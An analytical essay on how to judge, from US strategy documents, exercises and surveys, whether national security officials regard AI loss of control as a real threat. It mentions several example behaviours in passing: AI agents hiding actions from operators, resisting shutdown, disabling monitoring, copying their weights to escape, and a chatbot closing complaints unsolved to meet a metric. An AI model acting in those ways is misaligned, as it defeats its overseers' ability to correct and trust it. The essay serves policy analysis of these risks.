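# What strategy documents and exercises show about national security officials' views on AI loss of control

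## Loss of control and the officials whose views are in question

AI loss of control means that people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. It has since reached governments, including the officials who plan for wars, espionage and attacks on power grids. It is hard to establish whether those officials regard loss of control as a real threat, because they rarely give their views publicly under their own names. Outsiders have to work from presidential orders, intelligence assessments, studies that agencies bought from contractors, write-ups of crisis exercises and, lately, survey results. Much of this material comes from the United States.

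### Degrees of losing control

That definition is close to the one in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In that paper, control is lost when a human operator can no longer step in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition, which requires that one or more general-purpose systems be running outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely expensive or impossible. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the stricter definition and notes that the field has not agreed on one.

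Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared the rival definitions and found no consensus. They sorted loss-of-control scenarios by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. The mildest category, "deviation", causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and it falls short of the economic damage that US agencies use to mark a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps requiring vast resources. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and the standard example is human extinction.

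"Loss of control" can refer to events of very different severity, which matters when reading government texts. In a 2025 bill, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined a loss-of-control scenario to include an AI system that acts contrary to its instructions or beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that covers a coding assistant that deletes a file its user told it to leave alone. An official could take such events seriously and still think talk of extinction is silly, so asking whether someone "believes in" loss of control is useful only if the question specifies the degree.

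"Loss of control" also has older meanings. Stix and colleagues found US defense documents that use it for an enemy seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, for stolen or compromised information, and for mishaps in air combat. A search for the phrase in Pentagon publications will therefore return many results unrelated to AI escaping human control.

Some versions of loss of control don't require an AI with goals of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes adversarial from accidental cases. In one of his accidental cases, many automated systems compete for energy or financial liquidity and drain it before any human can intervene. *Reframing AI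 Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without an AI gaining it.

### Misalignment, misuse, accidents and theft

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends, or acts in ways, that its developers and operators did not intend. Suppose a shop tells its customer-service chatbot to reduce the number of open complaints, and the chatbot closes complaints without solving them. This can happen without anyone breaking into the system, because the target the shop set differs from what the shop wanted. Misalignment can also arise when the target is fine but the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

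The shop's chatbot is misaligned, but the shop hasn't lost control because it can switch the chatbot off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for a misaligned system to cause loss of control, it must also be able to evade oversight and resist countermeasures, and people must have deployed it somewhere it can do damage. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely but isn't strictly necessary. Stix and colleagues count "pure malfunctions", faults with no unintended goal behind them, as another possible trigger.

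Misuse is harm that a person or state does with an AI system that behaves as that user intends, as when a criminal has a model write malicious software. A government can deter, arrest or retaliate against the user, which it cannot do when no one is directing the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control separately from cyber misuse and from biological and chemical security. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, because a person could deliberately set a system to escape human control. But an official who warns that AI may help terrorists build a pathogen has expressed no view about loss of control.

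Accidents with simple automation are more similar to loss of control. A factory robot with a faulty sensor may injure a worker, but it will not try to prevent someone from pressing the stop button. The Institute for Security and Technology treats accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices as precedents, arguing that complex machines in those fields exceeded their operators' ability to intervene. The comparison seems right about speed and complexity, but it is less useful for understanding deception, self-copying and resistance to shutdown, which make loss of control a distinct subject.

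Model theft also differs from loss of control, because the thief controls the stolen model. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces, so a spy who copies them has a working system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless recommends that governments help protect weights as one measure for containing a loss of control. The two problems overlap because an AI system might escape by copying its own weights to an outside server. An official who orders that weights be guarded may therefore be worried about Chinese espionage, an escaping AI, or both.

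### Who belongs to the establishment

A national security establishment consists of a state's defense, intelligence and security agencies and the staff who coordinate them for its leaders. The United States coordinates them through the National Security Council (NSC), which was created by a 1947 law and is chaired by the president. The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a presidential memorandum issued that January, gives seats to the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense, treasury and energy, the attorney general and several others. The director of national intelligence, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, normally attend without a vote.

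Most of the council's work happens in the committees below it. Cabinet-level officials meet without the president as the Principals Committee, and their deputies meet as the Deputies Committee. Policy coordination committees handle day-to-day business, with assistant secretaries from the departments sitting under a chair from the NSC staff. That staff is small, and federal law caps its policy members at 200, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2017) describes a body that had nonetheless become a major factor in forming policy, although the president keeps the final decision. It is uncertain how far that still holds, because AFSA, the association of American diplomats, published an article in 2026 reporting that the council had lost a significant part of its staff and expertise over the previous year.

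The defense department is the largest part of this group. Recent documents call it the Department of War, while the statute keeps the name Department of Defense. It overlaps heavily with the intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community* lists 18 organizations, and nine of them belong to the defense department, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The CIA and the director's own office are independent, and the other seven are inside departments such as Justice, Energy and State. An "intelligence view" and a "Pentagon view" can therefore both come from defense department employees.

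Members of Congress oversee these agencies, fund them and receive their intelligence, but do not belong to them. Legislators have written some of the plainest official language on AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill explicitly mentions loss of control, and in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a provision barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill shows that two senators thought the risk worth legislating on, but it does not show what generals or intelligence analysts think. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore read too much into the bill when it took it as a sign that policymakers now see loss of control as a genuine national security concern.

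### Five kinds of source

Evidence about the officials themselves comes in five forms:

- A directive is a text that orders agencies to act, such as an executive order, a defense department memo or the 2025 memorandum that reorganized the NSC.
- A threat assessment is a text in which intelligence agencies state what they judge to be dangerous and how likely it is.
- A commissioned report is a study that a government pays outsiders to write and does not necessarily endorse.
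- A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants play officials responding to an invented crisis.
- A survey puts the same questions to many current or former officials and counts the answers.

Only some of these sources are meant to state beliefs. Intelligence agencies write threat assessments for that purpose, and survey respondents give their own opinions, though an agency's agreed judgment is very different from one person's anonymous answer. Presidents and defense secretaries issue directives to get something done. A president can order a precaution against a danger he thinks is remote, or leave out a danger that worries him greatly because another office is handling it.

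Commissioned reports also contain beliefs, but these are the contractor's. RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does a lot of government work, includes a standard notice in its publications that they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions in which current and former officials and analysts played members of the Principals Committee. The players faced a massive cyberattack and learned in the second round that uncontrolled AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were behind it. Because the scenario supplied the agents, players could discuss them without finding them plausible. RAND, not the government, initiated the exercise and funded it from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

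### Why officials' beliefs matter

In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that many conflicts arise from how leaders perceive a situation rather than from the situation itself. Leaders who see a neighbor's arms buildup as aggression will respond harshly, but they may not if they think the neighbor is afraid. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, apply his argument to AI and give it as their reason for surveying practitioners. Officials decide how governments use and regulate AI, and they will act on what they believe it can do.

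Outsiders' arguments about AI policy rely on assumptions, often unstated, about how national security officials view loss of control. In August 2026, for example, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers from leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced work. Officials would agree only if they thought loss of control was likely enough, or bad enough, to outweigh their fear of falling behind China. People who dismiss the hope that governments will slow development usually assume that officials don't think this. They can cite a June 2026 presidential memorandum ordering the Pentagon to bring in the newest models faster, but that order is compatible with several beliefs about the risk, including the belief that it is serious and that a rival would handle it worse.

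The same problem is more acute when officials must decide whether to cooperate with a rival. When participants in the RAND exercises thought China had launched the cyberattack, they wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought they could not do both. In a real crisis, officials might have to choose before anyone knew the cause, and an official who had never taken the possibility of an uncontrolled AI seriously would presumably blame China.

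Preparation also depends on whether officials believe the danger is real. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidental cases, modeled on stock market trading halts, and thinks governments could install them now with little political difficulty. For an adversarial system, his measures go as far as shutting down critical infrastructure, including power, and he accepts that these would need authorization at the national security level. Officials are unlikely to seek that authority, or rehearse using it, against a danger they consider science fiction. They might still harden the grid to protect it from hackers or storms.

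All of these arguments also assume that officials have a view, and many may not. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident and concluded that policymakers had a real gap in their knowledge of what such an incident could involve. By autumn 2026 they had less reason to treat loss of control as only hypothetical, because AI agents had entered real outside systems during tests in several separate incidents, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues date to July and August.

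## Deciding what would count as evidence of belief

It helps to decide what would count as evidence before opening any documents. Otherwise, a reader who already thinks generals worry about runaway AI can find that worry in almost any sentence about keeping systems under control, and a skeptic can dismiss the same sentence as boilerplate.

### Five levels of engagement

An institution can engage with a threat at five levels:

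1. It mentions the threat.
2. It states that the threat is possible.
3. It assesses how likely the threat is.
4. It plans for the threat.
5. It pays for preparation.

None of these levels implies the next. An agency might mention loss of control in a glossary, or in a list of topics that came up at a conference, without stating that it could happen. If it does state this, "could" might mean a chance of one in two or one in a million. An agency that thinks the chance is high might still make no plans, perhaps because its leaders think nothing would help. And staff might write a plan that nobody funds.

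Planners may prepare for a remote contingency without estimating its likelihood, and an agency may spend money on a danger because Congress told it to. So even spending doesn't prove that officials believe in the danger, though it is usually better evidence than a mention of it.

Company filings show that mentioning a risk can be weak evidence of believing in it. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 annual reports that US public companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024, but many of the passages were generic or lacked detail on what the company was doing about the risk. About a quarter of companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. Uberti-Bona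 Marin and colleagues suggest that these companies may see significant risks in AI even though it isn't central to their business. That is possible, but cautious lawyers would produce much the same pattern, because companies can be sued for leaving a risk out and the SEC had repeatedly warned them about AI disclosures.

Longer passages don't establish what officials believe either. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) measures how much detail 684 US federal documents on AI give about governance. The paper acknowledges that this measure can't show whether the rules would work in practice.

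### Sorting passages about control

The next problem is finding passages about AI loss of control. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched for words such as "artificial intelligence" and found that only two of a random sample of 385 matches were about something else. A search for "control" in defense documents would return far more irrelevant passages, because the word has older military meanings, as Stix and colleagues found.

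A keyword search would also miss passages that describe the danger in other words. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, defines the risk as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes. A good search would include those terms too.

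Someone then has to decide what each passage is about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* ties control to setting goals and achieving them, and complains that many writers discuss its loss without first establishing what it is. This suggests asking, for each passage, who or what would lose control, and to whom. There are five common answers:

- a foreign enemy, such as hackers who take over a drone
- a supplier, such as a company that withdraws a model the military relies on
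- a careless user, such as an analyst who pastes secrets into a public chatbot
- a faulty machine, such as a targeting system that misreads its sensors and fires
- a system pursuing ends of its own, such as an agent that disables its monitoring so that it can finish a task

Passages about faulty machines or systems pursuing their own ends are evidence of whether officials fear AI escaping human control, while passages about enemies, suppliers or careless users are not. An ordinary fault isn't misalignment, however. If it isn't clear which of these a passage is about, as with "America must maintain control of AI", the reader should mark it unclear and leave it out of the count.

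Two invented sentences show how this works. "The department will keep control of its AI models if a vendor ends its contract" commits the department to a plan, which is the fourth level of engagement, but the plan is for losing a supplier, not for AI loss of control. "AI agents could hide their actions from operators and resist shutdown" is about systems pursuing their own ends, but it reaches only the second level because "could" gives no likelihood.

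"Operators must be able to switch off any AI system that behaves unexpectedly" is harder to classify. Most people would probably think of a faulty machine, while someone who has read a lot about AI safety might think of a system resisting its operators. A workable rule is to choose "ends of its own" only when the text attributes a goal to the system or describes behavior, such as deception, that a fault wouldn't explain. Under that rule, the sentence counts as describing a faulty machine.

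### Testing whether two readers agree

Researchers call this systematic method content analysis and the sorting itself coding. They usually check the coding by having several people code the same material. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) sets out the conditions for a fair test. The coders should follow the same instructions and work separately, and other researchers should be able to find similar coders elsewhere. The passages should be independent of one another and sampled roughly at random.

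Suppose two readers each code 50 passages, answering yes if a passage is about a system pursuing its own ends:

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader A: yes | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Reader A: no | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 15 | 35 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 passages, or 0.80. Some of that agreement could be luck. Each reader answered yes 30 percent of the time, so if both had answered at random at that rate, they would both have said yes to 9 percent of passages (0.3 × 0.3) and no to 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7). Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

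κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Correcting for chance agreement matters because a reader who gives the same answer every time can still agree with a careful reader on most items. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, Bland gives an example in which one observer answers no to all 100 items and agrees with another observer on 80 of them, yet kappa is zero.

Whether a kappa of 0.52 is good enough is a matter of judgment. It counts as "moderate" on two common scales that Bland reproduces, but McHugh, writing for health researchers, considers anything below 0.60 inadequate. In a similar task in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements of the EU's AI Act, and kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. 0.52 would be near the bottom of that range, although *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological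 studies* cautions that kappas from different studies aren't reliably comparable.

The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 50 passages. Bland's formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − pₑ)²)), where p is observed agreement, pₑ is chance agreement and n is the number of passages. The standard error here is about 0.13, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.79. Coding 200 passages with the same pattern of answers would narrow the interval to about 0.39 to 0.66.

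A kappa of 0.52 suggests that the instructions mean something to both readers. It doesn't support a claim such as "15 of these passages are about misalignment", because at least one reader said yes to 20 passages and both said yes to only 10. The readers should discuss their 10 disagreements, tighten the rule and test it on new passages. McHugh equates a kappa of 0.50 to 0.60 with 40 to 50 percent of the data being wrong. That seems too harsh, since these readers disagreed on only a fifth of the passages.

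Kappa is a flawed measure for this subject because passages about AI with its own ends are probably rare in defense documents. Bland explains that when one category is rare, kappa is almost always small unless agreement is perfect. If two readers judged 50 passages, both said yes to one and no to 45, and each said yes to two that the other rejected, they would agree 92 percent of the time but have a kappa of only 0.29. McHugh therefore recommends reporting percent agreement alongside kappa.

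Hayes and Krippendorff would replace kappa with Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each reader says yes, so it can come out higher when one reader says yes systematically more often than the other. Alpha treats the readers as interchangeable, allows for missing answers and works for any number of readers. In the 50-passage example, both readers said yes equally often, so the choice of measure hardly matters, and alpha is about 0.53. *Inter-Coder Agreement*, a chapter of an online course book, applies a higher cut-off of 0.667, taken from Krippendorff.

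Two coders can also agree and both be wrong. Two AI safety researchers, for example, might consistently read sentences about machines malfunctioning as sentences about machines rebelling, and their kappa would still be high. It would be sensible to recruit at least one coder who knows defense writing and has no stake in the AI debate.

Language models can classify far more text than people can, but their results need the same checks. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a project from the Georgetown University research center CSET, compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950. "Governance failure" was among the most covered risks. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which presents results from the same work, warns against using that finding because the model didn't understand the category well enough. MIT also reports that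 the model tended to mark risks as covered when they weren't. For loss of control, that error would make officials look more worried than they are.

### How far a passage should move a reader

A passage can be about exactly the right threat and still be weak evidence that anyone believes in it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to work out how much it should count. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, write it in terms of odds:

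odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change how probable the claim is.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an agency's leaders regard loss of control as a real threat. The odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. The table shows how much each of three pieces of evidence, taken alone, would change that estimate. All the numbers are invented.

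| Evidence | Probability if leaders believe | Probability if they don't | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stock phrase about human control | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | about 36% |
| A funded office for loss of control | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | about 77% |
| Silence: a search finds no such office | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | about 21% |

For the stock phrase, the new odds are 0.43 × 1.29, or 0.555, and dividing 0.555 by 1.555 gives a probability of about 36 percent. The phrase is weak evidence because drafters would probably include it even if leaders didn't believe in the danger. If leaders do believe in it, a funded office is less than half as likely as the phrase. But a funded office is much stronger evidence of belief, because leaders who thought the danger was nonsense would rarely pay for one.

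Most disagreements will be about the probabilities in the "if they don't" column. If skeptical leaders would set up such an office 20 percent of the time, perhaps because Congress likes the idea, the ratio falls from 8 to 2 and the reader's estimate rises only to 46 percent. People who agree on the ratio can still reach different conclusions about what the leaders think if their starting estimates differ. Someone who began at 10 percent and accepted the ratio of 8 would reach only 47 percent.

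### When silence is evidence

The silence row uses the same assumptions as the office row. If 40 percent of believing leaders and 5 percent of unbelieving leaders set up an office, then 60 percent and 95 percent do not. Finding an office raises the probability of belief by 47 points, while finding none lowers it by only 9, because most agencies wouldn't have one either way.

This conflicts with the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld invoked in 2002 when inspectors had failed to find banned weapons in Iraq. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the saying is usually false. If bears leave tracks in snow, looking around a cabin and finding no tracks is some evidence that no bear came by. This holds only if somebody looked and tracks are more likely with a bear than without one. Stephens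 also imagines staying in the cabin with a friend who covers up any bear tracks, in which case clean snow is not evidence of whether a bear came by.

Government secrecy makes an unsuccessful search weaker evidence. If every office of this kind were classified, a public search would find nothing whatever the leaders believed, and the probability that they held the belief should stay at 30 percent. If half were classified, finding nothing would lower it to about 26 percent, compared with 21 percent if none were. Finding an office would still raise it to 77 percent.

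An AI strategy might also omit loss of control because a separate emergency plan covers it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* finds fairly little AI-specific coverage of finance and healthcare, although experts rated both as relatively vulnerable. The paper suggests a similar explanation, that existing laws may already deal with some of the risks.

What silence shows also depends on the silent person's motives. Young and colleagues propose a model in which people stay silent when they would like to make a claim but think it is false and face penalties for inaccuracy. They tested this on 325 British adults, who read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax policy had worked. Participants took the silence as evidence against whatever the politician would have liked to say. They drew a stronger conclusion when the politician was the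 finance minister. They also drew a stronger conclusion when the question came up in Parliament, where lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked it in the street.

The experiment shows how people reason, which may not be how they should, but the same considerations apply to officials. An agency asking for money to defend against rogue AI would benefit from describing the threat, so its silence would be evidence that it doesn't believe in the threat. A procurement chief who wants to buy AI quickly would benefit from denying the threat, so dodging a direct question from senators under oath would be mild evidence that the chief is privately worried. An office that knows little about AI may be silent because it has no view.

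The absence of a stock phrase can be more informative than its presence, because nearly everyone includes it. With the numbers in the table, a document has a 0.1 probability of omitting the phrase if the leaders believe and 0.3 if they don't, so an omission would lower the reader's estimate from 30 percent to about 13. But a new administration might drop the phrase for political reasons, and then those numbers would no longer apply.

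In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues against the view that absence counts as evidence only when finding something was highly expected. Scientists who study the distant past rarely expect to find much, yet they still use absence as evidence. Brewer thinks this is justified because it prompts researchers to investigate related hypotheses. Stephens's condition is weaker than the one Brewer rejects. It requires only that the evidence be more probable if the claim is true, and the office example meets it even though the chance of finding evidence is only 40 percent. Brewer's suggestion is still useful, because a gap in a defense document is a reason to check for a classified annex or another responsible office before concluding that nobody cares.

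### Copied passages

A reader should apply the ratio of 1.29 to each document containing the stock phrase only if the drafters decided afresh each time whether to include it, in a way that depended on what the leaders believed. Suppose an agency issues five documents with the phrase, and the drafters pasted it from the first into the other four. The phrase would appear in those four regardless of belief, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader should stay at the 36 percent reached after the first document. Applying 1.29 five times would wrongly raise the estimate from 30 percent to 60, and ten such documents would raise it to 84 percent.

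A repeated phrase is still weak evidence of belief when drafters only occasionally start from scratch. If a drafter pastes the phrase 80 percent of the time and otherwise starts from scratch, the phrase has a 0.98 chance of reappearing in the second document if the leaders hold the belief and a 0.94 chance if they don't. Its reappearance should raise the reader's estimate that they hold the belief by about one percentage point.

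Double counting is worse when the evidence is strong. A memo announcing an office, a strategy praising it and a press release about it all describe one office. Anyone who counted the ratio of 8 three times would end up more than 99 percent sure, when the evidence supports only 77 percent. The same mistake can happen across agencies or governments if their staff took the wording from the same outside report. Copies also distort the test of agreement between readers, because two people who agree about a sentence will presumably agree about every copy of it.

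The remedy is to trace a passage to its earliest version, count that version once, and then check what later drafters changed. A drafter who added a likelihood to an inherited sentence, or deleted the sentence, made a new decision, which should get its own likelihood ratio.

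## Establishing whose view a jointly written document carries

A change to a sentence carried over from an earlier text reflects a decision, but it may not be clear who made it or why. A strategy or an executive order passes through many offices, and people in each can add or remove words for reasons unrelated to what they believe. The US process is fairly well documented, partly because two lead drafters have described it in long interviews.

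### From tasking to signature

Work on a document begins with a tasking, an instruction to an office to produce it. Since 1986 the law has required presidents to send Congress a national security strategy, so a new one doesn't show that anyone has a new worry. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also began with an order, which President Trump signed within days of taking office. Dean Ball, the plan's main author, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy got the job almost at once.

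Whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence over the final one. Nadia Schadlow, who led the drafting of the 2017 National Security Strategy, explains in Statecraft's *How the National Security Strategy Gets Made* that the first text becomes the template everyone else must respond to. One person then "holds the pen" and decides between conflicting comments. Ball did this for most of the Action Plan, and he estimates that the late April draft was already about 75 percent similar to the published version. Much of a government-wide plan may therefore reflect the views of one adviser in an office that controls no budget.

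The drafter also decides whose comments to seek. *Entrée, Schemata, and Size of Effort*, a dissertation that covers the 2018 National Defense Strategy, finds that drafters make this decision among their earliest and keep making it throughout the process. Schadlow held about 12 significant meetings, mostly with assistant secretaries and their deputies. She sometimes circulated drafts as PDFs so that people could dispute her argument but couldn't easily change her words. Ball sent each agency only the groups of recommendations that concerned it, which amounted to 20 to 40 separate reviews. Agencies received the whole plan only at the end, when he asked them to approve just their own parts.

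Officials call this approval clearance. Agencies use it partly to protect their budgets. According to FPRI's *Waiting for the Documents* (2022), they fight to insert and defend language because a program that the strategy doesn't mention looks easier to cut. An Atlantic Council commentary warns that the process leads to a "Christmas ornament" problem, in which drafters add everything to the strategy whether or not it fits, and a tendency to water down anything interesting until it is innocuous. An agency with an AI safety office might ask for a sentence about loss of control mainly to protect the office. Reviewers would also be likely to water down a blunt statement that AI could escape human control.

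Clearance can also be rushed. Ball remembers having two hours to clear policy recommendations sent to him in memos with none of the context behind them. An office that raises no objection under those conditions may not have formed an opinion.

During Schadlow's time in government, the Treasury was less hawkish on China than the Defense Department and the National Security Council staff. When agencies disagree like this, cabinet secretaries or their delegates bargain until they reach a compromise or someone overrules them. An official may give up a sentence she believes in to keep one that matters more to her department.

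Lawyers then review the text. Under the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 11030* (1962), a proposed executive order goes to the Office of Management and Budget and then to the attorney general, whose Office of Legal Counsel checks its form and legality. Agency lawyers often comment as well, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation. The AI order that Trump signed in June 2026, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ends with provisions that make it subject to available funds and state that it creates no rights enforceable in court. Lawyers add such clauses for their own reasons, so the clauses don't show that Trump had doubts about the policy.

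The president can still stop or change a document just before signing it. Trump was due to sign the AI order on May 21, but the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks called him to object (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump signed a slightly different version on June 2. His signature made the order government policy, but it is weak evidence that he shared its concerns, since Axios had reported that he didn't really want to regulate AI (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

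Officials may also put part of a document in a classified annex, as they did with Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI. They do this because the passage could help an enemy, not because they doubt what it says.

### Whether a government can have a view

The political scientist Graham Allison argued that governments don't make policy as a single person would. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), he explained the US blockade of Cuba in three ways: as a rational choice by one decision-maker, as the output of large organizations following their routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests. Bargaining can produce a policy that no participant would have chosen alone. If a defense strategy results from such bargaining, it may not express a single Pentagon view.

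Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of Allison's models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Other critics have argued that the bargaining model underrates the president, who appoints most of the other participants and can overrule them. The 2026 AI order provides some support for both the bargaining model and these critics. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that a faction including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the risks of advanced AI models seriously and wanted the order signed, but Trump could cancel the ceremony on a few hours' notice.

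Kenneth Shepsle's 1992 article "Congress is a 'They,' Not an 'It'" gives a more mathematical reason for doubting that groups have intentions. The preferences of a majority can run in a circle. Suppose three agencies rank three possible passages on loss of control:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency A | strong warning | mild warning | no warning |
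| Agency B | mild warning | no warning | strong warning |
| Agency C | no warning | strong warning | mild warning |

Agency C would prefer no warning but thinks a strong one would at least bring in money. Two of the three agencies prefer a strong warning to a mild one, two prefer a mild warning to none, and two prefer none to a strong one. If the chair first asks them to choose between strong and mild, strong wins and then loses to no warning. If the first choice is between mild and none, mild wins and then loses to strong. The agencies have no majority view, so the published wording would reflect the order of the votes.

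Shepsle concluded that "legislative intent" is an oxymoron. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, shows that many legal theorists who disagree about much else share that doubt. The doubt applies less fully to the executive branch, where a president or a secretary can make the final decision and may have a clear intention, though that intention is only that one official's.

Even a single author may write something for its effect on readers. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which an insincere government can send as easily as a sincere one, from indices, which are hard to fake because they are tied to what a government can or intends to do. Most sentences in a published strategy are signals. Schadlow learned that countries wanted the strategy to name them as American priorities and that the State Department focused on how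 foreign governments would receive the text. A warning about runaway AI could likewise be meant to reassure allies or to prompt talks with China.

### Three agencies and two claims

Combining judgments can produce contradictions even when nobody is bargaining or posturing. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, analyze what they call the discursive dilemma, in which each group member's judgments are consistent but the majority's judgments contradict one another. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges.

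Suppose three agencies consider two claims about AI:

| | Systems may act against their operators | If so, present controls would fail | Both claims hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agency B | yes | no | no |
| Agency C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each claim has the support of two of the three agencies, but two agencies reject the conclusion that both are true. None of the agencies has made a mistake. C, for example, thinks the controls are poor but doubts that anyone will need them.

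What the agencies publish depends on the drafting procedure:

- If they vote on the two claims and the drafter adds whatever follows, they will warn that systems may act against their operators and that present controls would fail. Only A believes this.
- If they vote only on the conclusion, they will publish no warning. Readers won't learn that two agencies think systems may act against their operators.
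- If they vote on all three statements, they will publish both claims alongside a denial that both are true.
- If every agency must clear every sentence, C will block the first claim and B the second. The agencies may settle for a promise to "continue evaluating AI risks and safeguards".
- If one agency holds the pen and can overrule the others, it will publish its own view. B, for example, would write that systems may act against their operators but that present controls would cope.

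Suppose that, under a procedure like Ball's, B is responsible for the passage on how AI systems behave, C for the one on safeguards, and each clears only its own. Both claims will appear, and any reader can put them together. This would happen even if A didn't exist, and the document would then imply a conclusion that no agency accepts. Ball's practice of showing agencies the neighboring recommendations would make this less likely, but it wouldn't help if the two passages were in different chapters.

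A better voting rule wouldn't fully solve the problem. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, restate their theorem that no procedure can guarantee consistent results while meeting certain minimal conditions. Roughly, the procedure must accept any consistent set of individual judgments, weight everyone equally, reach a verdict on every question, and decide each proposition in the same way, using only the members' answers to that proposition. Real drafting fails at least one of these conditions. A penholder who overrules people doesn't weight them equally, and unanimous clearance leaves some questions unanswered.

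Unanimous clearance also makes silence hard to interpret. If ten agencies that take loss of control seriously must approve a plain sentence about it, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of accepting it, the sentence has only an 11 percent chance of surviving (0.8¹⁰). A vaguer sentence that each would accept with 98 percent probability has an 82 percent chance. If the agencies didn't take the threat seriously and each had a 30 percent chance of accepting the plain sentence, it would almost never survive. Its absence would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 0.89, which would lower a reader's estimate that the agencies take the threat seriously from 30 percent to only 28. Real agencies influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a blunt sentence in a fully cleared document is much more informative than a missing one, as long as the agencies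 read the document.

### The case for taking adopted text at its word

Some philosophers and lawyers think this skepticism goes too far. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit themselves argued that groups can hold beliefs of their own. A group may notice that its judgments conflict, revise one of them and then act on the result. Treating such a group as a believer helps predict its actions, even if most members don't share its belief. An agency that warned of loss of control, rewrote its testing rules in response and rejected contracts that violated them would fit this description fairly well.

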